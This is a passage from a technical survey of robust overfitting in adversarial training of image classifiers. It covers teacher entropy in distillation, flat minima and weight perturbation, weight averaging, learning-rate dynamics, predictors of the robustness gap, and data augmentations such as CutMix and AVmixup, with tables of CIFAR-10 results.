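This may explain why a more robust teacher often produces a less robust student. Researchers usually attributed the problem to the difference in size between the two networks. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) called that explanation incomplete and pointed to transferability, the share of attacks on the student that also work against the teacher. If an attack affects only the student, the teacher remains confident and its soft label is close to an ordinary one-hot label. Lee and Chung therefore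 weight each training image by how well its attack transfers.

In the 2026 work, Lee and Chung measure a teacher's uncertainty by its entropy on attacked versions of the unlearnable images:

$$H=-\sum_{c=1}^{10}p_c\log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the teacher's probability for class $c$, and the measure averages $H$ over the images. $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 when all ten classes are equally probable. The table compares four teachers of a ResNet-18 at 8/255.

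| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack | Teacher's entropy | Student's robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (Chen and Lee) | 56.94% | 1.906 | 55.47% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 64.20% | 1.582 | 53.48% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% | 0.872 | 44.39% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.38% | 0.198 | 41.85% |

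The student of the most robust teacher was 11 points less robust than the student of the least robust teacher. Ranking by entropy put the students in the correct order. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, where only 38 images were unlearnable, all four students scored within 2 points of one another.

Lee and Chung then tested 19 public robust networks as teachers. The correlation between a teacher's entropy and its student's robust accuracy was above 0.9, while the teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict a better student. To save computation, they took the unlearnable images from a single network instead of 60. The result was similar whether they trained that network with plain adversarial training or TRADES.

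The benefit did not depend on one distillation method. Lee and Chung tried five methods with a very low-entropy teacher (0.059) and a high-entropy teacher (1.882). The table shows the averages for a student at the end of training. Accuracies are in percent, and the last two rows are in percentage points.

| Measure | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered test images | 84.33 | 85.10 |
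| PGD with 20 steps | 42.46 | 54.97 |
| AutoAttack | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Robust generalisation gap | 53.20 | 28.13 |
| Decline from best checkpoint | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The 12.5-point difference under PGD is larger than the 6.7-point difference in late decline. If both were measured with the same attack, the student of the high-entropy teacher was also almost 6 points better at its best checkpoint. A good teacher therefore seems to do more than early stopping can. A bad teacher may be no better than having no teacher. Its student ended up about as robust under AutoAttack as the ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained to the end without a teacher, though the settings may have differed.

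Changing the teacher while keeping the student and method fixed shows that the choice of teacher matters, but not that entropy on the unlearnable images is the reason. The 19 teachers also differ in architecture, training data and training labels. A teacher that is uncertain about unlearnable images may also be less confident about all images, which could help the student in other ways. One could test whether entropy on the unlearnable images is the reason by softening a single teacher's predictions only on those images, then only on an equal number of learnable ones.

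Lee and Chung came closer to such a test with self-distillation. They trained one ResNet-18, saved its best and last checkpoints, and used each as the teacher of a new ResNet-18. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in the student, and the last one made it worse. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so the harm could not have come from features that a ResNet-18 cannot represent. More likely, the last checkpoint had memorised the hard training images and passed its confidence about them on to the student.

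## Flat minima, learning rates and the training objective

The best and last checkpoints of a training run have the same architecture, training set and loss function and differ only in their weights, so robust overfitting may depend on where the optimiser takes the weights late in training. Researchers have attributed robust overfitting to the shape of the loss surface there, the drop in the learning rate that lets the optimiser reach that region, and the loss function itself.

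### Flatness of the robust loss

The robust loss is the loss on attacked images. A minimum of this loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise it, and sharp if they raise it steeply. (A gradient penalty flattens the loss with respect to the image, which is a different property.)

Flatness could help because the loss surface for test images differs from the one for training images. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, its robust training loss is $a(w-1)^2$, and its robust test loss is $a(w-1.1)^2$. Training converges to $w=1$, where the test loss is $0.01a$. This is 0.1 for a flat minimum with $a=10$ and 2 for a sharp one with $a=200$.

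Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness on CIFAR-10. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in robust loss under a random change $\nu$ to the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

A lower value means a flatter minimum. In each layer, the norm of the weight change can be up to half the norm of the weights. The attack starts from scratch for each changed network, since the old perturbations might not work against the new weights. The worst-case measure replaces the average over $\nu$ with a maximum. It limits the change to 0.075% of the norm of each layer's weights, because the loss rises very quickly in the worst directions.

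The limits are relative to each layer because many networks can have their weights rescaled without changing the function they compute. Stutz and colleagues rescaled one network without affecting its robustness. Its curvature in the sharpest direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights), was 1,990 originally, 505 after they doubled the scale and 7,936 after they halved it. Raw curvature therefore cannot be used to rank networks whose weights differ in scale.

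They trained ResNet-18 networks for 150 epochs at 8/255 and estimated robust error with AutoAttack. The table shows some of their results, with errors in percent and gaps in percentage points. All columns except the last describe the end of training.

| Training | Robust error, training images | Robust error, test images | Gap | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust test error, early stopping |
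|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 10.7 | 62.8 | 52.1 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6 |
| Label smoothing | 8.0 | 61.2 | 53.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0 |
| Weight averaging | 10.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 | 53.0 |
| Entropy-SGD | 46.1 | 58.6 | 12.5 | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9 |
| TRADES | 15.8 | 56.7 | 40.9 | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 43.1 | 54.3 | 11.2 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6 |
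| Cyclic learning rate | 35.4 | 53.6 | 18.2 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 53.6 |

Label smoothing uses soft labels without a teacher. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find wide valleys. The test figures come from 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

In plain adversarial training, both flatness measures worsened as soon as the robust test loss began to rise, and early stopping selected flatter weights. Across all the networks, robust test loss correlated more strongly with average-case flatness (0.85) than with worst-case flatness (0.54).

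A correlation with robust loss is weaker evidence than one with robust error. A network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, and an overfitted network's robust test loss can reach about 4. Lowering the loss on one attacked image from 4 to 2.5 raises the true class's probability from 1.8% to 8.2%, but the network may still choose the wrong class. Label smoothing, for example, nearly halved average-case flatness but lowered robust test error by only 1.6 points.

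Confidence may also account for part of the correlation. Doubling all of a network's output scores leaves its decisions unchanged, but on an image the network gets confidently wrong, it roughly doubles both the loss and the rise in loss when the weights change. A network could therefore score badly on both measures simply because it is overconfident.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, builds flatness into training. It attacks the weights as well as the images:

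$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\nu}\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+\nu,\;x_j+\delta_j,\;y_j)$$

The maximum over $\nu$ equals the robust training loss at $\theta$ plus the largest rise that an allowed change to the weights can cause, so AWP minimises the loss and its sharpness together. A training step runs as follows:

1. The training program attacks a batch of images with PGD, using the current weights.
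2. It computes the gradient of the loss on these images with respect to the weights and takes a step that increases the loss. In each layer, it scales the step to a fixed fraction of the length of the layer's weights, commonly 1%.
3. It adds this step to the weights and computes the gradient of the loss at the new point.
4. It removes the step and updates the original weights with the gradient from the new point.

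If the original weights lie in a narrow valley, the second step moves them up its wall, and the gradient there pushes the network towards wider valleys. This adds about one forward and backward pass, so a training step with a 10-step attack needs 12 passes instead of 11.

In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, AWP reduced the robust generalisation gap by 40.9 points, from 52.1 to 11.2. But 32.4 of those points came from higher error on the training images, and only 8.5 from lower error on the test images. Most of the improvement on test images disappears with early stopping, since the two methods' best checkpoints differ by one point, or ten of the 1,000 images. AWP also needs a large enough weight perturbation, because Stutz and colleagues still saw robust overfitting with a small one.

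The cyclic schedule reached a similar test error without perturbing the weights. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum in the table by the average-case measure and had a gap of only 12.5 points, but its best checkpoint was 2.3 points worse than plain adversarial training's. Some flatness therefore accompanies good results, but flatter minima do not always give better ones.

### Weight averaging

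Weight averaging leaves the training steps unchanged. The program keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of those the optimiser has visited, and it uses only this copy for testing. A common version updates the average after each step:

$$\bar\theta_{t}=\tau\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\tau)\,\theta_{t}$$

With $\tau=0.999$, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or about two and a half epochs with batches of 128. Suppose the optimiser alternates between two points, 0.1 to either side of the bottom of a valley, and the loss rises by 100 times the squared distance from the bottom. Each point then has an excess loss of 1, but their average lies at the bottom and has no excess loss.

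In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging lowered robust test error by 2.8 points at the end of training and by 1.6 at the best checkpoint. The error at that checkpoint, 53.0%, is the lowest in the table, although its lead over several others could easily be due to chance. The gap hardly changed, and the error still rose by 7 points after the best checkpoint, as one would expect if all the recent weights in the average had already overfitted.

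Weight averaging usually flattens the loss on unaltered images, but with it the average-case flatness of the robust loss was slightly worse than in plain adversarial training, so flatness does not explain the gain.

### What happens after the learning rate drops

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, try to explain why robust test error first falls and then rises after a drop in the learning rate. They start from a limit on how sharp a valley the optimiser can remain in. Along one direction with curvature $\lambda$, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. If $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, the steps overshoot by more each time and the weights leave the valley. With momentum $\kappa$, which carries over part of the previous step, the condition for staying is

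$$\lambda < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

At the usual momentum of 0.9, the curvature can be at most 38 with a learning rate of 0.1, 380 with 0.01 and 3,800 with 0.001. Training can therefore reach regions ten times sharper after each drop in the learning rate.

Inside a valley the weights never come to rest, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the gradient along direction $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ the resulting variance of the weights. Xu and Zhang approximate the loss near the current weights by a quadratic and derive the product of curvature and variance once the fluctuations are steady:

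$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta\,\gamma_i}{(1-\kappa)\Big(2-\dfrac{\eta\lambda_i}{1+\kappa}\Big)}$$

Half of this product is the average loss that the fluctuations add in that direction.

Their bound on the robust loss for new images is PAC-Bayesian. Such a bound treats the trained weights as a random draw from a distribution and adds a penalty for how far that distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. With high probability, the expected robust loss on new images is at most the sum of these terms:

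- the robust training loss near the current weights, corrected for the position of their average;
- half the sum of curvature times variance over all directions;
- the complexity penalty, which grows as the weights concentrate in a smaller region;
- a remainder from the quadratic approximation, and constants that do not depend on the trained weights.

In an invented example, the curvature along one direction quadruples and the gradient noise along it doubles after the learning-rate drop. Xu and Zhang measured increases of the same size between epochs 100 and 150.

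| Stage | Learning rate | Curvature | Gradient noise | Curvature × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Just after the drop | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Later, at the same learning rate | 0.01 | 80 | 2 | 0.13 |

Just after the learning rate drops, the weights settle closer to the minimum along the sharp directions, and the second term of the bound falls about twentyfold. As training continues, the weights move into sharper regions and the term more than doubles, but it stays far below its value before the drop. The account therefore explains why test error later rises better than it explains how much it rises.

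Xu and Zhang trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 with Rice and colleagues' schedule. At every epoch, they estimated the 20 largest curvatures and the gradient noise in the same directions. In adversarial training, both were small until the first learning-rate drop at epoch 100, then grew while robust test error worsened. In ordinary training, both also grew after the first drop but fell almost to zero after the second. AWP limited both, but its robust training loss remained high, and Xu and Zhang suggest that it penalises curvature too much. Larger attack budgets led to higher curvature and worse robust test loss.

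They also argue that a low adversarial loss requires high curvature. To first order, the adversarial loss includes the size of the input gradient, which adds a non-negative term to the Hessian. This term is plausible under an L2 budget. In their derivation for the L-infinity budget, however, only input values whose derivative is exactly zero contribute to it, so it may add little on CIFAR-10.

The complexity penalty is a larger problem. A tenfold fall in the variance along one direction raises the penalty by only about 0.005, which is negligible over the 20 directions Xu and Zhang tracked. But a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the same fall in just 1% of the directions would raise the penalty by more than 500. Xu and Zhang use the 20 directions to follow trends and do not claim to calculate the whole bound.

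Xu and Zhang's batch-size experiment is also hard to reconcile with their main account. Larger batches reduced the gradient noise and left the curvature about the same, so curvature times variance should have fallen, yet late robust overfitting became worse. They explain this by the complexity penalty, the same term they consider too small to matter when the learning rate drops. Because they can invoke either term, their account is difficult to refute without calculating both in full.

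### Which measures predict the gap

Dong and colleagues found that flatness tracked the gap between training and test robustness fairly well in a small set of networks. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested flatness and many other measures on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, which varied in architecture, training method, number of attack steps, optimiser (SGD or AWP), batch size, augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The gaps under 10-step PGD ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks resisted the attack on every training image, but none did so on more than 65% of the test images.

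The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the gap and each measure, which is calculated on the training images. A positive correlation means that networks with a higher value of the measure tend to have a larger gap. The last column covers only networks with an average loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, which excludes those that never learned to resist the attack.

| Measure | All networks | Loss at most 1.5 |
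|---|---|---|
| Margin: lead of the true class in probability, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Cross-entropy loss, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.76 |
| Smoothness: difference between clean and attacked outputs | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Smoothness: local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Flatness: rise in loss under random weight changes | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Flatness: rise in loss under the worst weight change | −0.07 | −0.26 |
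| Norm of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.63 |

The margin on attacked training images is the best predictor of the gap, but networks with larger margins have larger gaps. Kim and colleagues warn against increasing the margin beyond a certain point, and found the most robust networks at a training loss between 0.5 and 1.0. However, much of the correlation follows from the definition of the gap, because the margin largely reflects robust accuracy on the training images, which is one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap. The margin also had a correlation of 0.60 with robust accuracy on the test images, so across all networks a larger margin went with both a larger gap and better test results. The ordinary networks contribute to both correlations, since they have almost no margin under attack, no robustness and no gap.

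The smoothness measures also gave unexpected results. TRADES lowers the difference between clean and attacked outputs during training, but networks with a smaller difference tended to have a larger gap between training and test robustness. The local Lipschitz constant no longer correlated with this gap once the analysis excluded networks with a high loss.

Flatness was a poor predictor of the gap between training and test robustness, and the relationship was sometimes the reverse of what was expected. Among networks that fitted the attacked images and trained without early stopping, those with sharper minima under the worst weight change often had smaller gaps. Stutz and colleagues mostly compared flatness with robust test loss, so this result does not directly contradict theirs. Kim and colleagues found that flatness under random weight changes was more closely related to robust test accuracy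 than to the gap, with flatter networks being more accurate. Flatness may therefore be informative about how robust a network is, but not about how much of its training robustness it loses on new images.

Other measures correlated with the gap only within one group of networks. Boundary thickness, which measures the width of the transition between two classes, had almost no correlation with the gap over the whole collection. Among networks from plain adversarial training, a thicker boundary clearly correlated with a smaller gap. Including networks trained with TRADES and a related method hid this pattern, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

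The norm of the input gradient was the most dependable measure among networks with similar losses on attacked training images, and its correlation with the gap was −0.35. Kim and colleagues see this as support for using the norm as a regulariser. But networks with smaller input gradients on the training images tended to have larger gaps, so penalising the norm could widen the gap even if it made the network more robust overall.

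Kim and colleagues then examined more than 100 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The margin measures and the input gradient still correlated with the gap between training and test robustness. In the main collection, no measure was reliable in every setting. The study used 10-step PGD, so the rankings might differ under AutoAttack.

### The attacker's objective

All these accounts take the loss used in adversarial training as given. In a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) argues that adversarial training should instead be cast as a non-zero-sum game. The usual min-max problem is zero-sum because the attacker raises the same cross-entropy loss that the trainer lowers. But both ultimately care about errors, for which cross-entropy is only a surrogate.

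Cross-entropy loss is a suitable surrogate for the error rate in training because a low loss guarantees a low error rate. If a network misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least 0.69. An average robust loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most about 10% against the same attack.

An attacker who raises an upper bound on the error has no such guarantee. Suppose one perturbation of a frog photograph leaves the frog class at 40% and each of the other nine classes at 6.7%, while another leaves the frog class at 48% but raises "bird" to 52%. The loss is 0.92 for the first and 0.73 for the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first, and the network trains on it, although only the second causes a mistake.

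An attacker who wants errors should instead maximise the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. The trainer can still minimise cross-entropy on the resulting images, but the game is then no longer zero-sum. Finding the best perturbation may require an attack towards each of the nine wrong classes, as in one component of AutoAttack, which adds computation to training.

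The attacker's objective does have this flaw, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, the baseline network was trained only on cross-entropy attacks, and its robust error was 10.7% on the training images and 62.8% on the test images. If those attacks had missed many harmful perturbations during training, AutoAttack should have found them on the training images too. Training with a different attack could still change which features the network learns, or how soon it begins to memorise.

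An objective that prevents robust overfitting may not raise peak test robustness. Stutz and colleagues eliminated the late rise in robust test error by clipping the weights to a limited range, but the error was 56.5%, compared with 54.6% for plain adversarial training with early stopping. A non-zero-sum objective must have lower error under AutoAttack than that early-stopped network to count as more than protection against training for too long.

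## Augmenting the training images

Data augmentation changes the training images instead of the optimiser or the loss. The training program randomly alters each image every time it uses it, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. This is an obvious remedy if the gap between training and test robustness comes from too few images or from memorised noise, and it works well in ordinary training. Researchers disagreed for several years about whether anything beyond the simplest augmentations helps in adversarial training.

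### What happens to the image and its label

A flip mirrors the image from left to right, usually with a probability of one half. A crop pads each side of the image with 4 blank pixels, making it 40 × 40, then cuts out a random 32 × 32 window. The window has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions, so flips and crops together turn one photograph into 162 versions, all with the same label.

Crops can remove a noise feature near the edge of an image. Suppose the bright speck in the photograph of a truck is a single pixel in the corner. The crop window includes it in 5 of 9 horizontal positions and 5 of 9 vertical ones, so it appears in 31% of crops. In the other 69%, the network has to recognise the truck without it. A speck in the middle of the image appears in every crop, and convolutional layers can still detect it after it has moved, so flips and crops do little to stop the network from relying on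 it.

Cutout blanks out a square patch at a random place and keeps the label. A patch 14 pixels wide covers up to 196 of the 1,024 pixels, or 19%. It can hide a speck anywhere in the image, but also a robust feature such as the truck's wheels. When the wheels are hidden, the network can fit the image only if it has learned another feature of trucks, such as the cargo bed.

Mixup blends two training images and their labels:

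$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The program draws $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, which gives values between 0 and 1, mostly near the middle when $\alpha$ is large. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 for a ship and a frog, the label is 70% ship and 30% frog. Blending also weakens every contrast. Where the frog photograph is plain, the ship's hull goes from 90 levels darker than the water to 63. An attack after the mixing can reduce this difference by 16 levels, to 47. A horizon with a contrast of 20 levels shrinks to 14, which the attacker can reverse. Mixup therefore makes faint robust features useless on that image, while a speck with a contrast of 60 levels would survive. It limits memorisation more through the varying partner image and the soft label, which discourages confidence, than through the weaker contrast.

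CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights the two labels by area. A 16 × 16 patch covers a quarter of the image, so a frog image with a ship patch of that size is labelled 75% frog and 25% ship. Every pixel keeps its full contrast. As in Cutout, the patch can hide noise or a robust feature, and the network must also recognise the ship from a fragment.

### Cutout and Mixup against early stopping

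Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and Mixup on a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained against 10-step PGD at 8/255. They tried a range of strengths for each and kept the one with the lowest robust test error at the end of training. This was a patch length of 14 for Cutout and an $\alpha$ of 1.4 for Mixup.

| Training | Robust test error, best checkpoint | Robust test error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
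| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |

Neither Cutout nor Mixup matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Small Cutout patches did not prevent robust overfitting, and large ones made the network worse on both training and test images. Combining the augmentations with early stopping was barely better than early stopping alone. Mixup's best checkpoint was 0.4 points better than the best one without it, a difference of 40 test images that could easily be chance.

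These trials varied the strength of one augmentation at a time, with one architecture and without weight averaging. Under those conditions, Cutout and Mixup reduced the late decline without raising the peak. Two other groups had reached the same negative conclusion by early 2021, so it was reasonable to believe that augmentation beyond cropping does not help adversarial training.

### Why weight averaging changed the result

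Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, overturned that belief by testing the augmentations together with weight averaging. They began by observing that averaging recent weights helps most when all those weights are good. In their runs, the average covered about ten epochs. It combines many equally good networks if robust accuracy is level during those epochs, but includes overfitted weights if robust accuracy is falling.

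Without averaging, the robust test accuracy of the network trained with Mixup stayed level after the learning rate dropped, but below the peak that cropping alone had reached. With averaging, the robust test accuracy of the network trained with crops slowly declined after the drop, while that of the network trained with Mixup kept improving until it was higher.

CutMix did better still when combined with averaging, because it also prevented the late decline in robustness and so left many more good checkpoints to average. Without averaging, its best checkpoint was about as robust as the best one from cropping, which agrees with what Rice and colleagues had found for Cutout.

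For the final comparison, Rebuffi and colleagues trained wide residual networks with TRADES for 400 epochs. The baseline used cropping as its only augmentation. Every network used weight averaging, as well as early stopping based on 1,024 validation images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classified correctly under both AutoAttack and another multi-target attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. All figures are percentages.

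| Network | Unaltered, crops | Robust, crops | Unaltered, CutMix | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32 | 54.44 | 86.09 | 57.50 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 84.89 | 55.13 | 86.18 | 58.09 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 85.80 | 55.69 | 87.80 | 59.25 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02 | 57.17 | 87.25 | 60.07 |

CutMix added about 3 points of robust accuracy at every size and also improved accuracy on unaltered images. The gain is much larger than the variation between runs. Across ten WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with each method, the standard deviation was 0.39 points with crops and 0.24 with CutMix. Mixup added only 0.91 points, and this gain is less certain.

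Rebuffi and colleagues therefore disagree less with Rice and colleagues than it seems. The two groups also used different losses, networks and training lengths, but Rebuffi and colleagues tested their own set-up with and without averaging, and CutMix had an advantage only with averaging. The baseline also used averaging, so averaging alone cannot explain the 3-point advantage either.

Stable accuracy late in training cannot be the whole explanation, because Cutout did not prevent robust overfitting in these experiments, yet with averaging it also clearly beat the baseline. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest diversity as a further reason. For 10,000 images from each augmentation, they found the nearest neighbour among the training images, test images and other augmented images. They measured distance with LPIPS, which compares images through a network's internal features. The nearest neighbour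 was a training image for 95.9% of the Mixup images, 94.2% of the Cutout images and 84.0% of the CutMix images. For real photographs from a larger collection, training and test images each made up about 30% of the nearest neighbours.

CutMix images differ more from the original photographs than Mixup or Cutout images do, but most still lie close to one of the originals. This limits how far CutMix can replace a larger training set. It is also consistent with CutMix's limited effect, since even the largest network trained with it classified only 60.07% of the attacked test images correctly. That was a record in 2021 for training without added images. The WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues has since reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, but with generated images in its training set.

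### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling argued in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) that augmentation can help without weight averaging if it has the right balance of hardness and diversity. Hardness is how difficult the altered images are for the network to fit under attack. Diversity is how many different alterations the network sees, and increasing it acts somewhat like enlarging the training set. Harder augmentation reduces robust overfitting, but if the images become too hard for the network to fit, accuracy falls on both unaltered and attacked images. *AROID* (2023), a method that learns an augmentation policy during training, builds on this argument.

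This gives a second reason for the negative results of Rice and colleagues. Enlarging the Cutout patch makes the images harder but adds little diversity, since every image still has one blank square. The images may become too hard for the network before they are varied enough to prevent overfitting. Combining several milder alterations can add diversity without making the images too hard.

*Affinity and Diversity* (2020) explored a similar idea in ordinary training. It measured how close augmented images stay to the original distribution and how complex they are to learn. Neither measure alone predicted which augmentations worked on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the best ones balanced the two. Switching an augmentation off at the right time could also improve accuracy, and sometimes made a harmful augmentation useful.

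The right level of hardness is probably lower in adversarial training, because the attack already makes the images hard. Network size matters for the same reason. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 extra photographs, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised that of a WideResNet-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%. They attribute the drop to the smaller network's limited capacity.

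*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) addresses the capacity problem by training on one version of each photograph with a simple augmentation and several with complex ones. Each version is attacked separately, using only two steps to limit computation. The simple version keeps some of the training data similar to the test images, while the complex ones add diversity. The method also uses weight averaging, so its results do not isolate the effect of augmentation.

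Li and Spratling's scheme, IDBH, combines shifted crops, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing, which resembles Cutout. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that IDBH's score in the most demanding robustness test fell only slightly, from 50.66% at the best checkpoint to 50.00% at the last. With the paper's own training recipe, SimpleAT, the score was 51.54% at both checkpoints, and weight averaging raised it to 52.30%.

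The ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained with plain adversarial training fell from 47.74% at its best checkpoint to 41.84% under AutoAttack. The settings may differ, so IDBH's advantage of about 3 points at the best checkpoint is only a rough estimate. If the advantage is real, IDBH improves the best checkpoint as well as protecting against training for too long. Averaging then adds less than a point, so it seems much less necessary with a varied augmentation than it was with CutMix.

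### Augmentations that reduce robustness

AutoAugment and RandAugment apply operations such as rotations and colour changes, using policies that their developers tuned for ordinary training. In a comparison by Rebuffi and colleagues, both raised accuracy on unaltered test images but gave lower robust accuracy than crops alone, even with weight averaging.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested RandAugment's operations separately. The experiments used a ResNet-18 and a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have far fewer images than others, and measured robustness with 20 steps of PGD. Only one operation, a change of contrast, improved robustness by itself. Three clearly reduced it:

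- Solarize, which inverts all brightness values above a threshold;
- AutoContrast, which stretches the brightness values to fill the whole range;
- Equalize, which spreads them evenly over the range.

Contrast stretching could cause a harm specific to adversarial training. If AutoContrast doubles the contrast of a faint horizon from 10 levels to 20, the horizon survives the training attack and the network learns to rely on it. In an unaugmented test image, where the contrast is still 10 levels, an attacker can reverse it. The augmentation would then create "non-effective features" like those Yu and colleagues describe. The experiments do not test this explanation.

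*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* attributes the poor results to the limited diversity of any single operation. The three operations that were harmful on their own contributed to robustness as part of RandAugment's full set, which supports this explanation. RandAugment as a whole helped here but did harm in Rebuffi and colleagues' work. The long-tailed training set may explain the difference, since its rare classes have the most to gain from extra variety. The benefit may also be overestimated, because it was measured with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

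### AVmixup and overfitting to adversarial features

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, designed an augmentation around the attack. They argue that adversarial training overfits to features that look robust only because the training set is small. In their model, each image has one robust feature whose average is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, and $d$ non-robust features with a much smaller average $\pm\eta$ and more noise. In the training sample, $c$ of the non-robust features happen to look exactly like the robust one.

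Adversarial training removes the weight from the other $d-c$ features, because the attack can reverse them, and relies on the robust feature and its $c$ imitators. On new images the imitators turn out to be noisy, and the classifier's score varies too much. Lee and colleagues prove that the variance on new images would be lowest if each of the $d-c$ discarded features kept a weight of

$$w_B = \frac{c}{cd+2c+1}$$

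when all the weights sum to 1. They call the drift from this value towards zero adversarial feature overfitting.

With 99 non-robust features, 9 of them imitators, $w_B$ is about 0.0099. Setting it to zero makes the variance on new images about nine times larger. But robustness also depends on the average score. If $\eta$ is 0.15 and the attacker can shift every feature by 0.2, the overfitted classifier has an average score under attack of +0.035 in favour of the correct class. The classifier with the lowest variance has −0.041, because it gives more weight to features that the attacker can reverse. The theorem therefore does not show that keeping $w_B$ nonzero improves robust accuracy.

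Lee and colleagues respond to the diagnosis with softer labels. AVmixup first computes the usual PGD perturbation $\delta_x$ and extends it by a factor $\gamma$ to a point they call the adversarial vertex. It then trains on a random point between the original image and the vertex:

$$x_{av}=x+\gamma\,\delta_x,\qquad \hat x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x_{av},\qquad \hat y=\alpha\,\phi(y,\lambda_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2)$$

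Here $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $\phi(y,\lambda)$ is a label that gives the true class a probability of $\lambda$ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set $\gamma=2$, $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$. The label for an unaltered image of a frog therefore gives "frog" a probability of 1, while the label at the vertex gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1.

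Suppose PGD raises a pixel's green value from 120 to 128. The vertex has a value of 136, outside the budget. With $\alpha=0.75$, the training image has a value of 124, and its label gives the frog class 77.5% and each other class 2.5%. At the edge of the budget, where $\alpha=0.5$, the label gives the frog class 55%, whereas plain adversarial training would give it 100%.

Lee and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table uses the CW loss, which compares the true class's score with the highest score among the other classes. All figures are percent accuracy on test images.

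| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.88 | 62.68 | 47.69 | 46.34 | 47.35 |
| With label smoothing, 80% for the true class | 87.28 | 66.09 | 53.49 | 50.87 | 50.60 |
| With AVmixup | 93.24 | 78.25 | 62.67 | 58.23 | 53.63 |

AVmixup's advantage over plain adversarial training shrinks from 15.0 points under 10 steps of PGD to 11.9 under 20 steps and 6.3 under CW. Label smoothing, which is much simpler, comes within 3 points of AVmixup under CW. On CIFAR-100, AVmixup leads plain adversarial training by 13.3 points under PGD but by only 0.5 under CW, where label smoothing beats both. AVmixup's advantage depends so strongly on the attack that part of it may come from gradient masking.

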